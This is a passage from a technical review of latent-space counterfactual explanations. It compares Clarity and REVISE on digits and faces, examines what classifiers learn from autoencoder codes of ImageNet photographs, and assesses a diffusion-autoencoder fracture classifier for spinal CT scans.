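The explanation also accounts for the meaningless 1. Once the code enters the thin layer, the image classifier's probability for the target class, p, rises sharply to 0.99 and the search stops, even if the image there is unrealistic. Continuing may not help much, because the slope of the usual loss, −log p, with respect to the target class's raw score is −(1 − p), which shrinks to 0 as p approaches 1. Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues call this the plateau effect in the 2024 conference version of *Clarity*.

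### How well the explanation holds up

Frenzel, Teleaga and Ushio had already given much the same account of VAEs in *Latent Space Cartography* (2019). They noted that the boundary between two categories may take up a small volume of latent space but correspond to a vast empty region of image space. They also expected a step near the centre of the latent space to cover a greater variety of images than an equal step near its edge, because training packs the codes most densely at the centre.

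Theobald and colleagues supported their account with a second comparison. They tracked the output of the same image classifiers as a 5 changed into a 1 along two paths, one that blended the pixels of the two images and one that went through the latent space. As they predicted, the probability changed over a shorter stretch of the latent path. But the difference could come partly from the images along each path. In the pixel blend, the 5 fades out while the 1 fades in, whereas the decoder bends one digit into the other. Measuring how much the decoded image changes at each step along the latent path would test the compression more directly.

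It is also unclear how tightly this VAE packed its codes. In the thesis, the Kullback–Leibler term, which pulls codes towards the centre, has a weight of only 0.001. If the reconstruction loss is an average over the 784 pixels, this is close to the equivalent weight in a standard VAE, which is 1/784, or about 0.0013. If the loss is a sum over pixels, the term is about a thousand times weaker than in a standard VAE, and the one-dimensional example would exaggerate the compression.

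The thesis also tests other code sizes. With 8 numbers, the counterfactual was faint and no longer resembled the original. With 32 and with 64, the method produced arbitrary symbols, as REVISE had done with 16. Theobald explains that a larger latent space has more sparse regions where the search can stop. This fits the original account, but it also means that training on codes does not by itself give realistic counterfactuals. The benefit seems to depend on a code just large enough to draw the digits.

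Adversarial training may explain part of the smoothness. In a linear classifier, it works somewhat like a penalty on large weights, which flattens the probability curve. The latent classifiers received this training on latent codes, and the researchers drew the curves through the latent space. A fairer test would repeat the comparison without adversarial training, or decode perturbed codes into images and train the image classifiers on those.

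The rises and falls in the image classifiers' curves also have more than one possible cause. Theobald and colleagues attribute them to poor calibration, meaning the probabilities don't match how often the classifier is right. *LeapFactual* (2025) says that a path between two classes in a densely filled latent space may pass through regions belonging to other classes. If the decoded image briefly looks like a 5 on the way from 6 to 3, a good classifier should lower its probability for 3.

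The latent classifier's smooth curve might also become steeper if the decoded images were re-encoded before classification. *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* (2021) decoded codes from a two-dimensional VAE for digits and encoded the results again. Neighbouring codes moved apart most at the boundaries between clearly different images, such as two different digits. A code halfway between two classes may therefore end up on one side or the other after re-encoding. The curves in *Clarity* show g(z) rather than g(E(D(z))), the score the system would give the decoded image that a person sees.

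### What the ensemble adds

The full Clarity method averages the loss over all the latent classifiers:

(1/M) · Σ L(gₘ(z'), y') + λ · d(z, z')

M is the number of classifiers, which is 50 for the digits in the thesis. The latent classifiers differ most where the training data provide little evidence about the right answer. A code that one of them scores high by mistake will probably not score high for all, so averaging steers the search away from such codes. Averaging also makes the gradient depend less on any one training run. With the ensemble, the 3 made from a 6 improved slightly, and the 1 made from a 5 finally looked like a 1.

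An ensemble of 50 image classifiers barely improved REVISE. The one-dimensional example suggests why. If each image classifier puts a sharp boundary at a different place in the gap, their average rises gradually across all 8 units in image space, but the whole rise still fits into 0.025 units in the codes.

In a search from 3 to 8, REVISE with the ensemble spent more than 200 steps near a local maximum and ended with an unrealistic image, while Clarity produced a recognisable 8. In a talk on *Clarity*, Theobald (2023) described the test of realism as "systematic visual inspection". The thesis adds a numerical test, IM1, for 100 random digit counterfactuals. IM1 divides the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained only on the target class by that of an autoencoder trained only on the original class, so a lower score means that the image looks more like the target class.

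| Method, digits | IM1 | Distance moved in the codes |
|---|---|---|
| pixel search | 1.06 | 4.82 |
| REVISE with ensemble | 0.93 | 2.76 |
| Clarity | 0.68 | 3.34 |

Clarity's lower IM1 supports the visual impression, although, as Theobald points out, an autoencoder can sometimes reconstruct an unrealistic image well. Clarity also moved further through the latent space than REVISE. All methods stopped at a probability of 0.99, but a classifier with a smooth curve reaches that threshold after moving further than one with a steep curve. Some of the added realism may therefore come from moving further into the target class. Comparing the methods at equal latent distance would show how much of it does.

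### Hair colour in photographs of faces

The researchers repeated the comparison on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, with classifiers for hair colour. Each code had 128 numbers, and each ensemble had 20 models. To check the role of distance, they ran REVISE once measuring distance between images and once measuring it between codes.

Overall, the methods gave similar results, but Clarity could stay closer to the original photograph, while REVISE sometimes also changed the person's gender or face, or added makeup. The researchers called the findings mostly preliminary and wanted to confirm them with a VAE that produces less blurry images. The 2024 version uses a code of 512 numbers and again reports fewer distortions with Clarity.

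The thesis's measurements on 50 faces are less clear. IM1 was slightly better for REVISE (1.24) than for Clarity (1.35). The average distance moved in the codes was 10.38 for REVISE and 9.73 for Clarity. Both differences are small compared with the variation between faces, and if the two sets of results are independent, neither difference exceeds its standard error.

A counterfactual that stays closer to the photograph isn't always a better explanation, though it is better if the aim is to change only hair colour. If blond hair is more common among the women in the data, an image classifier may use facial features or makeup to predict it. A counterfactual that adds makeup would then reveal something true about f. But the decoder may have added the makeup only because it varies with hair colour, as in the two-pixel example, so someone would still have to test the makeup alone.

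### Do the two kinds of classifier learn the same thing?

With accuracies of 99% and 96%, the two kinds of classifier assign different labels to between 3% and 5% of test images, or 300 to 500 of MNIST's 10,000 test digits. The disagreement is 3% if the latent classifier repeats every error of the image classifier.

Two image classifiers with 99% accuracy can disagree on at most 2% of images, so the 2022 figures imply a real difference in labels between image and latent classifiers. The later figures weaken this conclusion. The thesis gives the latent classifiers 97% accuracy, which implies disagreement on 2% to 4% of images. The conference version gives them 98%, which implies 1% to 3%, so the disagreement could be no larger than between two image classifiers. These limits also apply only to test images, not to the edited codes on which the explanations depend.

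The interpolation curves are better evidence of a difference. Between the 6 and the 3, the image classifiers' curves rise and fall, while the latent classifiers' curves only rise. If the curves differed only in steepness, the classifiers could be using the same pen strokes and drawing the same boundary, with one giving less extreme probabilities. But rescaling the latent classifiers' probabilities without changing their order can't produce a curve that rises and falls, so the two kinds of classifier respond differently to the same changes, at least along that line. The curves can't establish which features cause this, because the decoder changes many parts of the digit at once.

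Better-looking counterfactuals are even weaker evidence. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) distinguishes plausibility, how well a counterfactual fits the data, from faithfulness, how well it fits what the model has learned about the data. The symbol REVISE produced is a poor picture of a 1, but the image classifier scores it as one. Clarity's clean 1 may hide this weakness in the image classifier, because Clarity never uses that classifier.

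A difference between two sets of counterfactuals need not come from the encoder, either. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) put linear classifiers on top of frozen, pretrained image encoders. On MNIST, two encoders were within about one percentage point of each other in accuracy, but how often a short search could change the decision differed by 65 points. The search had the same maximum length for both encoders, so some of this gap may reflect the scale of their features. But retraining only the classifier on fixed features also changed the counterfactual results substantially, while accuracy stayed about the same. In *Clarity*, this kind of variation is unlikely to explain the curves, given the 50 training runs, but it could explain individual pictures.

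A Clarity counterfactual explains Clarity's own latent classifier, which is the deployed model in the terms used earlier. Theobald and colleagues write that Clarity "does not serve as a debugging tool" for an external classifier, because it needs its own classifiers.

The thesis uses Clarity in this way on simulated galaxies. A latent classifier labels each image as an isolated galaxy or overlapping galaxies. Theobald scaled the images so that an isolated galaxy had a peak brightness of 0.5, hoping the classifier would rely on shape. To turn an overlapping scene into an isolated one, the method merged the two galaxies into one with a brightness of about 0.5. To turn an isolated galaxy into an overlapping scene, it tended to add a galaxy on top of the existing one, which raised the peak. Theobald concluded that the classifier still relies mostly on brightness. That is plausible, but overlapping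 galaxies are usually brighter at the peak, so the decoder would tend to change brightness and shape together even if the classifier used only shape.

### Two missing measurements

*Clarity* reports neither how often the two kinds of classifier agree image by image nor how often its counterfactuals change an image classifier's decision. The experiment already had everything needed to measure both. The researchers could have run the 50 image classifiers on the images that Clarity decoded and counted how often the decision changed. Running each image classifier on counterfactuals made for the other 49 would have provided a baseline, since even two image classifiers will not always agree.

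Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026) nearly made the second measurement in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*. Their method, PLACE, searches codes but keeps the image classifier, and adds a term that favours codes typical of the target class. They compared it with REVISE and Clarity on digits and smiling faces. All three methods reached 100% validity, meaning every counterfactual changed the classifier's decision.

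The paper does not specify which classifier judged Clarity's images. If it was the image classifier that PLACE and REVISE explain, every counterfactual made for the latent classifiers also changed an image classifier's decision. This would be strong evidence that the explanations transfer, although the earlier two-pixel example shows that this can happen even when the classifiers share no feature. If it was Clarity's own ensemble, the 100% shows only that the search succeeded every time. The paper does not report agreement image by image.

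Its other results only partly favor Clarity. On digits, Clarity's and REVISE's counterfactuals were almost equally far from the original (13.87 and 13.83), and their codes were almost equally typical of the target class. On faces, Clarity's images were much more realistic by a standard measure that compares the statistics of generated and real images (105 against 443, where lower is better). Clarity was slower than REVISE in both tests, taking 41 seconds against 0.57 on digits. Theobald and colleagues had found Clarity about ten times faster, but the setups differ, and the reported time may include work other than the search.

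*Explaining Deep EEG Emotion Classifiers with Central Counterfactuals* (2026) decodes each edited latent code into an EEG signal and encodes it again. It counts a flip only if the re-encoded signal gets a different class from the original brain recording. Applied to Clarity, this check would test whether the latent classifier gives the decoded digit, after re-encoding, the label that the search reached.

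## ImageNet: what classifiers can learn from compressed images

Theobald and colleagues' latent classifiers were only one to three percentage points less accurate than their image classifiers on handwritten digits. Photographs are a harder test because they have backgrounds and textures and fall into many more classes. Most of the relevant experiments use ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

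An encoder may discard information, which a classifier trained on the codes then can't learn from. It can also change the form of the information it keeps, making some features easier to use and others harder. A latent classifier and an image classifier can therefore rely on different features even when the decoder reproduces every image almost perfectly.

### What reconstruction training keeps

In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) tested whether the parts of an image that matter most for reconstruction also matter most for classification. They used TinyImageNet, a smaller, low-resolution version of ImageNet, and found the directions in pixel space along which the images vary most. In photographs, these are mostly broad patterns of brightness and colour. They removed some directions from every training and test image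 and trained a small convolutional network on what was left.

The network reached 45% accuracy with only the highest-variance directions, which account for 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with only the lowest-variance directions, which account for 20%. The two sets overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%. A linear autoencoder trained on squared error keeps the highest-variance directions, just as the encoder in the two-pixel example kept the pixel that varied most and dropped the one that determined the label.

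The comparison somewhat favours the low-variance directions, because there are far more of them. A different division between coarse structure and fine detail can also make coarse structure the more informative part. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained a larger network on 200 ImageNet classes and reached 64.5% accuracy with only coarse structure and 51.6% with only fine detail. Fine detail still contains a lot of class information, given how little it contributes to the pixel error.

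How much this matters depends on the images. Balestriero and LeCun calculated how well the best linear code of each length suited classification. For images without backgrounds, a code one-fifth as long as the image was nearly sufficient. For TinyImageNet, the fit improved only in proportion to the code's length, so no code shorter than the image was fully sufficient. Finer classes and higher resolution also worsened the fit. Digits on a plain background are therefore a favourable case for latent classifiers.

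During training, autoencoders learned the high-variance directions first and the low-variance ones exponentially more slowly, so an encoder may still lack class information even when its reconstructions look good.

A low reconstruction error also does not guarantee a code that is useful for classification. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes with identical settings, except that they also trained one autoencoder in each pair to produce codes that a classifier could use. At the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. The gap remained when they trained a nonlinear classifier on the codes from the trained autoencoders.

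Training the autoencoder to fill in hidden patches of the image can also improve the codes, although the best patch size depends on the dataset. By contrast, Balestriero and LeCun proved that, for linear autoencoders, adding Gaussian noise to the pixels makes no difference to classification. *Masked Autoencoders Are Effective Tokenizers for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that masking also improves the codes of modern autoencoders. In a two-dimensional map of the codes, classes overlapped heavily for a plain autoencoder and a VAE but formed distinct clusters after masked training.

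### Separating lost information from a change of form

We can train a third classifier on decoded images to tell the two effects apart. The decoder is a fixed function of the code, so a decoded image can't contain any information about the class that the code lacks. So if a classifier does worse on codes than on decoded images, missing information can't be the reason.

In *Towards Image Understanding from Deep Compression without Decoding*, Torfason, Mentzer and colleagues (2018) made this comparison on ImageNet with an autoencoder built for image compression. Its encoder turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a code, a grid of 28 by 28 positions with 8, 16 or 32 numbers at each, rounded to a limited set of values. They froze the autoencoder and trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, on the decoded images. For the codes, they removed the network's early layers, which work at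 higher resolution, and added more of the later ones until the amount of computation was almost the same. ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs classified 71.06% of test images correctly.

| Bits per pixel | Accuracy on decoded images | Accuracy on codes | Drop from originals to decoded images | Further drop to codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.635 | 68.26% | 67.68% | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| 0.330 | 65.18% | 64.78% | 5.88 | 0.40 |
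| 0.098 | 55.30% | 55.18% | 15.76 | 0.12 |

Nearly all the loss comes from compression, and the form of the codes adds little to it. In another task, which was to label every pixel with the object it belongs to, the codes gave better results than the decoded images at the strongest compression (54.62 against 52.97 on a measure of overlap with the correct regions).

This result can be reconciled with Balestriero and LeCun's because the codes in this experiment are long. The shortest has 6,272 numbers, compared with 16 for the digits, and a deep network can combine them in ways that a linear classifier can't. Another finding by Torfason and colleagues agrees with Balestriero and LeCun's work. Training the autoencoder and the classifier together raised accuracy at the strongest compression by about two points but hardly changed the quality of the decoded images.

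### Codes from image generators

Newer work mostly uses the VAEs inside image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which generate a code and then decode it into an image. *Distilling Diffusion Models into Conditional GANs* (2024) reports that VGG16, an older convolutional network, reached 71.59% accuracy on ImageNet when trained on pixels and 64.25% when trained on Stable Diffusion codes. With batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network during training, accuracy was 73.36% on pixels and 68.26% on codes.

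The paper attributes the gap to information lost in compression, but the experiment can't establish that without a classifier trained on decoded images. Batch normalisation adds no information to the codes, yet it reduced the gap from 7.3 points to 5.1, so at least part of the gap probably came from difficulty in training.

Much simpler classifiers do far worse on such codes. In *Geometric Autoencoder for Diffusion Models* (2026), a linear classifier reached about 5% accuracy on ImageNet with one such code and 63.4% with one of the paper's own codes. On smaller ImageNet images, *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) reports 8.00% for a linear classifier and 12.34% for a nonlinear one. *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (2026) found that a linear classifier could extract much less class information from a Stable Diffusion code than from the features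 of networks trained for recognition.

Despite these low figures, the codes still contain class information, since VGG16 reached 68% on codes of the same kind. But a classifier needs several layers of processing to extract it. The same is true of raw pixels, on which linear classifiers also do badly. This matters for latent counterfactuals because some methods put only a small classifier on the codes. Such a classifier may have to rely on the features that are easiest to extract, while the image classifier can use others.

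With enough data, the accuracy gap can almost disappear. In *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP*, Becker, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on 2.7 billion pairs of captions and codes from the VAE of the image generator SDXL. The model classifies an ImageNet photograph by comparing the photograph's code with a text description of each class, without training on ImageNet labels. The smaller version reached 68.8% accuracy, compared with 66.5% and 72.8% for two pixel models of similar size. The larger version reached 73.5%, compared with 69.2%, 70.2% and 73.5% for three pixel models of similar size.

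The models did not all have the same training data, and the codes came from 512-by-512-pixel images, while the pixel models used images of 224 to 256 pixels on each side. The larger images may have made up for some of the detail lost in compression. Even so, the results make it unlikely that such codes lack most of what a classifier needs.

Becker and colleagues also tested how re-encoding affects accuracy. On codes that an image generator had produced, the smaller model was 81.7% accurate when it classified them directly and 82.0% when the researchers decoded and re-encoded them first. For the larger model, both figures were 84.6%. Re-encoding error had little effect on overall accuracy, although some predictions could have become correct while others became wrong. A counterfactual search also moves codes towards a decision boundary, where a small error is more likely to change the label.

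Latent classifiers can even outperform image classifiers when computing time is fixed. Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2026), in *The Learnability Gap in Medical Latent Diffusion*, gave ImageNet classifiers 24 hours on one processor. The latent classifier reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 63.0%, compared with 45.9% for the image classifier. Distilling the latent classifier from an image-based teacher raised its score to 71.1%. However, the image classifier had to decode every image first, and it processed about 50 images per second, compared with 3,200 for the latent classifier. At those speeds, the image classifier would have gone through the training set about three times in a day, and the latent classifier more than 200 times. The result is evidence that using latent codes saves computation, but it doesn't settle which input contains more usable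 information.

On medical images, the same researchers found that classifiers did worse on codes than on decoded images. They suggest that autoencoders spread class information across fine spatial patterns and combinations of channels, which the decoder has learned to undo but a convolutional classifier has trouble using. They did not test this explanation directly.

### What happens to small cues

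Encoders are most likely to lose fine detail, and Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured how much is lost. They passed their 200-class training set through the VAEs of three image generators, trained new classifiers on the reconstructions, and tested them all on photographs that had not gone through a VAE.

| Training images | Accuracy, full images | Accuracy, fine detail only | Accuracy, coarse structure only |
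|---|---|---|---|
| originals | 73.0% | 51.6% | 64.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 reconstructions | 70.5% | 37.6% | 63.1% |
| SDXL reconstructions | 69.7% | 37.1% | 62.8% |
| Flux reconstructions | 70.6% | 37.7% | 63.4% |

Accuracy drops by about 3 points on full images, but by about 14 for classifiers that see only fine detail. Overall accuracy can drop only slightly even when one kind of feature changes a lot, probably because coarse structure is enough to classify most of the images. An image classifier could still use the fine detail, and a counterfactual made through the VAE might not reproduce that detail correctly.

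However, the 14 points may overstate the loss of information. The VAE may have removed fine detail, or altered it in a consistent way, so that the classifier learned patterns that real photographs don't have. Testing the same classifiers on reconstructions would help distinguish these cases.

Some subtle cues survive encoding. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) trained classifiers to recognise which generator had produced an image. Accuracy stayed above 99% after a VAE re-encoded every image. It was 99.43% when patches of 32 by 32 pixels were shuffled, so the classifier doesn't need the overall layout. But accuracy was also nearly perfect under moderate blur, which suggests that the cue isn't confined to the finest detail. A medical shortcut such as a hospital's staining style might therefore survive encoding too, while a hairline crack might not.

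### Easy features and predictive features

Even if an encoder keeps all the information in an image, it can change which features a classifier learns. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how often the feature alone gives the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A feature is more available if it has larger values or covers more of the image, and less available if the network has to undo a complicated transformation to recover it.

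The researchers generated data with two features, each with its own predictivity and availability, and compared trained networks with the statistically best classifier. They defined shortcut bias as a network's reliance on the more available feature minus the best classifier's reliance on it. When one feature was right 90% of the time and the other was right 85% of the time but had values 64 times as large, networks relied on the larger feature more than the best classifier did. Deeper networks had a stronger bias, and linear networks had little.

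The same effect appeared in images. Each image contained a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when it was less predictive. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds, the network relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at recognising birds on the wrong background.

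For a network with one hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule. The network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

Here a is the scale of the feature in the input, and μ is the distance, in standard deviations, from each class average to the midpoint between the classes. A feature that predicts the class correctly 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that does so 85% of the time has μ = 1.04.

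Suppose a texture predicts the class correctly 90% of the time and a background colour 85%, and both have scale 1 in the image. The texture's product is 1.28 and the colour's is 1.04. If an encoder halves the scale of the texture, no information is lost, because doubling the value would restore it. But the texture's product falls to 0.64, so a network trained on the codes would be more sensitive to the colour. In the two-pixel example, rescaling changed a linear classifier only if training penalised large weights, but by this rule it can change a nonlinear network without that penalty.

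The rule gives the direction of the preference but not its size, so a factor of two may have little effect in practice. Availability may also be hard to measure separately from correlation with the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability differently, and there a shortcut's availability rose with that correlation.

Better reconstruction can make the class harder to extract. *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (2025) compares a VAE with an autoencoder whose decoder is a diffusion model, on handwritten digits and with codes of only two numbers. The VAE's codes formed clusters for different digits. The diffusion autoencoder mixed the digits more, because its codes also had to describe fine detail that all digits share. The clusters separated better with longer codes.

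Some direct evidence suggests that the choice of encoder affects how much a classifier relies on shortcuts. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tests a classifier that models what the images of each class look like and picks the class that fits best. The researchers trained it once on VAE codes and once on codes of the same size from a simpler encoder, which kept only the four highest-variance components of each image patch. On Waterbirds, the classifier scored 79.4 with the VAE and 61.7 with the simpler encoder, though the VAE had also learned from additional images, which may explain some of the difference. The simpler encoder did better on the two other datasets, so neither encoder is a reliable defence against shortcuts.

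### Do the classifiers make the same mistakes?

No published study seems to train matched image and latent classifiers on ImageNet and compare the features they use, though suitable tests exist. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) measures a classifier's accuracy on images with the texture smoothed away and on images with the shapes broken up. Among the ordinary image classifiers it tested, convolutional networks relied more on texture, while transformers were almost balanced. A latent version of the test would have to check that the encoder handles such unusual images properly, because otherwise a low score could come from the encoder rather than the classifier.

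A simpler first step is to check whether both classifiers get the same images wrong. Two classifiers with high accuracy will agree on many images by chance, so *Beyond accuracy* (2020) measures error consistency, the overlap beyond chance:

κ = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

The observed overlap is the share of images that both classifiers get right or both get wrong. If their accuracies are p and q and their errors are independent, the expected overlap is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For two classifiers that are each right on 800 of 1,000 images, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.

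| Errors | Both right | Both wrong | Observed overlap | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| identical | 800 | 200 | 1.00 | 1 |
| partly shared | 720 | 120 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| independent | 640 | 40 | 0.68 | 0 |
| never shared | 600 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

Accuracy is 80% in every row. The accuracies that Torfason and colleagues report don't determine κ either. At their mildest compression, 68.26% and 67.68% are compatible with any κ from −0.47 to 0.99. A value near either end is unlikely, but only comparing the two classifiers image by image could narrow the range. The natural baseline would be κ for two image classifiers that differ only in their random starting weights.

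A high κ would still not prove that two classifiers use the same features, since blurred or mislabelled photographs can cause errors in any classifier. κ also depends on the test images. In the two-pixel example with the lossy encoder, the two classifiers shared no feature, and their κ is 0 on original images. On decoded images they make the same errors, so their κ is 1. Error consistency between an image classifier and a latent classifier is therefore informative only if the image classifier receives the original photographs.

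## Spinal fractures: a latent classifier used as the diagnostic model

Agreement with an image classifier matters less when the latent classifier itself makes the diagnosis. Atad, Schinz and colleagues built such a system to detect collapsed vertebrae in CT scans (*Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder*, 2024). Its diffusion autoencoder describes each image with two codes, and its linear classifier receives only one of them.

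### Two codes for one image

Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021), in *Diffusion Autoencoders*, introduced this design. It builds on diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. Training mixes an image x₀ with random noise ε:

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

As the step t increases, αₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the mixture contains less of the image and more noise. A network has to predict ε from the mixture. In a diffusion autoencoder, the network also receives a semantic code z = E(x₀), which has 512 numbers in both studies. The encoder and the network train together to minimise

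‖ε̂(xₜ, t, z) − ε‖²

where ε̂ is the network's prediction. When the mixture contains little noise, most of the image is still visible and the code adds little. When the mixture is almost pure noise, nearly all the information about the image has to come from the code. This rewards the encoder for describing the overall content of the image, and it requires no labels.

The decoder produces an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps, using the semantic code at each one. These steps add no new randomness, so the process can also run backwards, from an image to the noise pattern that would produce it. This pattern, called the noise code, is as large as the image and carries the detail that the semantic code leaves out.

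For 128 by 128 pixel colour photographs of faces, the noise code has 49,152 numbers. Keeping the semantic code but replacing the noise code with random noise raised the average squared reconstruction error from about 0.00006 to 0.007, more than 100 times as large. The faces kept their overall appearance, but details of the hair, skin, eyes and mouth changed.

The semantic code suits simple classifiers, unlike the image-generator codes in the ImageNet experiments. Preechakul and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict 40 facial attributes from it and reached an average AUC of 0.925. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

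But a good reconstruction no longer shows that the classifier has the information it needs. Preechakul and colleagues point out that the noise code lets their autoencoder reconstruct even unfamiliar kinds of images well, although the semantic code may describe those images poorly. A hairline crack could be clearly visible in the reconstruction but missing from the classifier's input.

Decoding the same semantic code with several random noise patterns is a better test. *Latent Diffusion Autoencoders* (2025) reports doing this with brain scans. For a patient with Alzheimer's disease, the reconstructions consistently had enlarged ventricles and a smaller hippocampus, so the semantic code contained these signs. However, these are large anatomical changes, and the paper shows only two people.

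### Reflecting a code across the boundary

Atad and colleagues trained their autoencoder on 12,019 CT slices of 96 by 96 pixels. Each slice is centred on one vertebra and also shows its neighbours. They then trained linear classifiers on the semantic codes of labelled slices. Radiologists grade vertebral fractures on the Genant scale, from 0 for no fracture to 3 for a severe one. Because the labels were noisy, the researchers counted only grades 2 and 3 as fractures in training. The labelled data contained 146 slices with fractures of these grades and 4,124 healthy ones.

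If the classifier has weights n and bias b, the signed distance of a code z from the decision boundary is

dist(z) = (n·z + b) / |n|

The counterfactual is the mirror image of the code on the other side of the boundary:

z' = z − 2 · dist(z) · n/|n|

The formula printed in the paper omits the direction n/|n|, so it subtracts a number from a vector, but the accompanying text makes clear that the researchers mean a reflection. An invented example with two-number codes shows the difference. Let n = (3, 4), b = −5 and the original code be (2, 1), with positive distances for fractures. The length of n is 5, so the distance is (6 + 4 − 5)/5 = 1.

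| Code | Value | Distance from the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| original | (2, 1) | 1 |
| nearest point on the boundary | (1.4, 0.2) | 0 |
| reflection | (0.8, −0.6) | −1 |
| printed formula, subtracting 2 from each number | (0, −1) | −1.8 |

With weights of (3, −3), subtracting the same number from both coordinates wouldn't change the score at all.

The reflection moves a code twice the distance to the boundary. A scan that the classifier scores as clearly healthy becomes one that it scores as clearly fractured, which makes the difference easier to see but exaggerates the change needed to flip the diagnosis. The reflected code also gets the opposite diagnosis by construction, so a 100% flip rate in the latent space would not be a finding.

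Atad and colleagues also use the distance to estimate a fracture's severity. They fit a line that converts distances to grades, using the average distances of grades 0 and 3, and round the result. If those averages were −2 and 4 in the example, each grade would span two units. To show the original code as grade 3, the method would move it three units along n/|n|, to (3.8, 3.4). The pictures can therefore show intermediate grades, although the classifier learned only from healthy vertebrae and clear fractures.

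### The cost in accuracy

As a baseline, the researchers trained DenseNet121, a convolutional network, directly on the images. They also tried codes from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Some of the classifiers were support vector machines (SVMs), which place the boundary between classes to leave a wide margin on either side. The table gives the AUC for detecting fractures and, for grading them, the macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall and weights each grade equally.

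| Classifier | Detection AUC | Grading F1, trained on grades | Grading F1, from distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear layer on semantic codes | 0.96 | 0.23 (did not converge) | 0.44 |
| SVM on semantic codes | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| SVM on GAN codes | 0.74 | – | – |
| DenseNet121 on images | 0.98 | 0.65 | – |
| linear layer on plain autoencoder codes, different test split | 0.70 | – | – |
| linear layer on VAE codes, different test split | 0.77 | – | – |

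The last two results come from earlier work that used 3D volumes and different test data, so they are weak evidence that a diffusion autoencoder is better than a plain autoencoder or a VAE. The comparison with the GAN is fairer.

With an AUC of 0.96 instead of 0.98, the classifier ranks a healthy vertebra above a fractured one twice as often, in 4% of pairs instead of 2%. The gap in grading is larger. The best grading result, 0.59, came from an SVM trained directly on the grades, but the graded counterfactuals use the distance from the detection boundary, which reached 0.51. Replacing the line with a cubic curve and adding grade 2 to the calibration raised this to 0.56, so equal steps through the latent space probably do not correspond to equal increases in severity.

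The linear layer and the SVM use the same codes, but the linear layer is better at detection and the SVM is better at grading by distance. They must rank some scans differently, so their weights point in different directions and their counterfactuals differ. With 512 weights and only 146 clear fractures, many directions may separate the training data about equally well. The graded pictures come from the SVM, so they don't explain the linear layer, which achieved the AUC of 0.96.

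On smaller datasets, latent classifiers matched or beat DenseNet121. For diabetic eye disease, with 1,200 photographs, their AUC was 0.82 to 0.83, against 0.81 for the image classifier. For swelling around brain tumours, it was 0.57 to 0.63, against 0.49, but the image classifier did no better than chance there, so it is not a useful baseline. When labels are scarce, classifying from the latents of an autoencoder trained without labels may not reduce accuracy.

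### What the edited scans revealed

Some of the counterfactuals looked right. A healthy vertebra collapsed as the researchers moved its latent code towards fracture, and a collapsed one regained height as they moved its code the other way. Other counterfactuals suggested problems with the classifier.

In one convincing failure, the classifier's output rose through the fracture grades while the central vertebra, which it is supposed to grade, stayed the same and the one above it collapsed. Nothing in the autoencoder's training singles out the central vertebra, and Atad and colleagues conclude that the latent code does not separate its fractures from those of its neighbours.

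When the researchers pushed codes further in the healthy direction, a lung appeared next to the spine. The lungs lie beside the upper part of the spine, where fractures are less common, so the edit had in effect moved the vertebra upwards. A two-dimensional map of the codes supports this explanation, because the codes clustered by position along the spine and many of the fractures fell in the lower-back cluster. Position is therefore a shortcut in the code that predicts the label.

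The appearance of lung in the edited scan doesn't prove that the classifier uses this shortcut. The edit changes the code only in the direction of the classifier's weights, but the decoder can turn one change in the code into several visible changes, as it did in the two-pixel example. The lung also appeared only when the edit was large, so it may have little to do with the decision about the original scan. Someone could test for the shortcut by replacing the tissue around a vertebra with lung, without changing the bone, and running the altered scan through the encoder and classifier.

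In brain scans, counterfactuals for swelling also changed the size of the brain. Clinicians suspected that the model was responding to how high the slice cut through the head. A spinal disc edited to show the most severe of five grades of wear looked like grade 2 to a clinician. Either the classifier's criteria for severe wear differ from the clinician's, or the decoder failed to render the change.

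Even before any editing, the GAN's reconstruction of a fractured vertebra had lost most of the fracture cavity, though it looked similar to the original overall. A counterfactual that starts from such a reconstruction would be misleading. The diffusion autoencoder preserved the shape much better, but its reconstruction also uses the noise code, so this doesn't show that the semantic code contains the cavity. The AUC of 0.93 with semantic codes, against 0.74 with GAN codes, is better evidence that these codes contain useful information about fractures.

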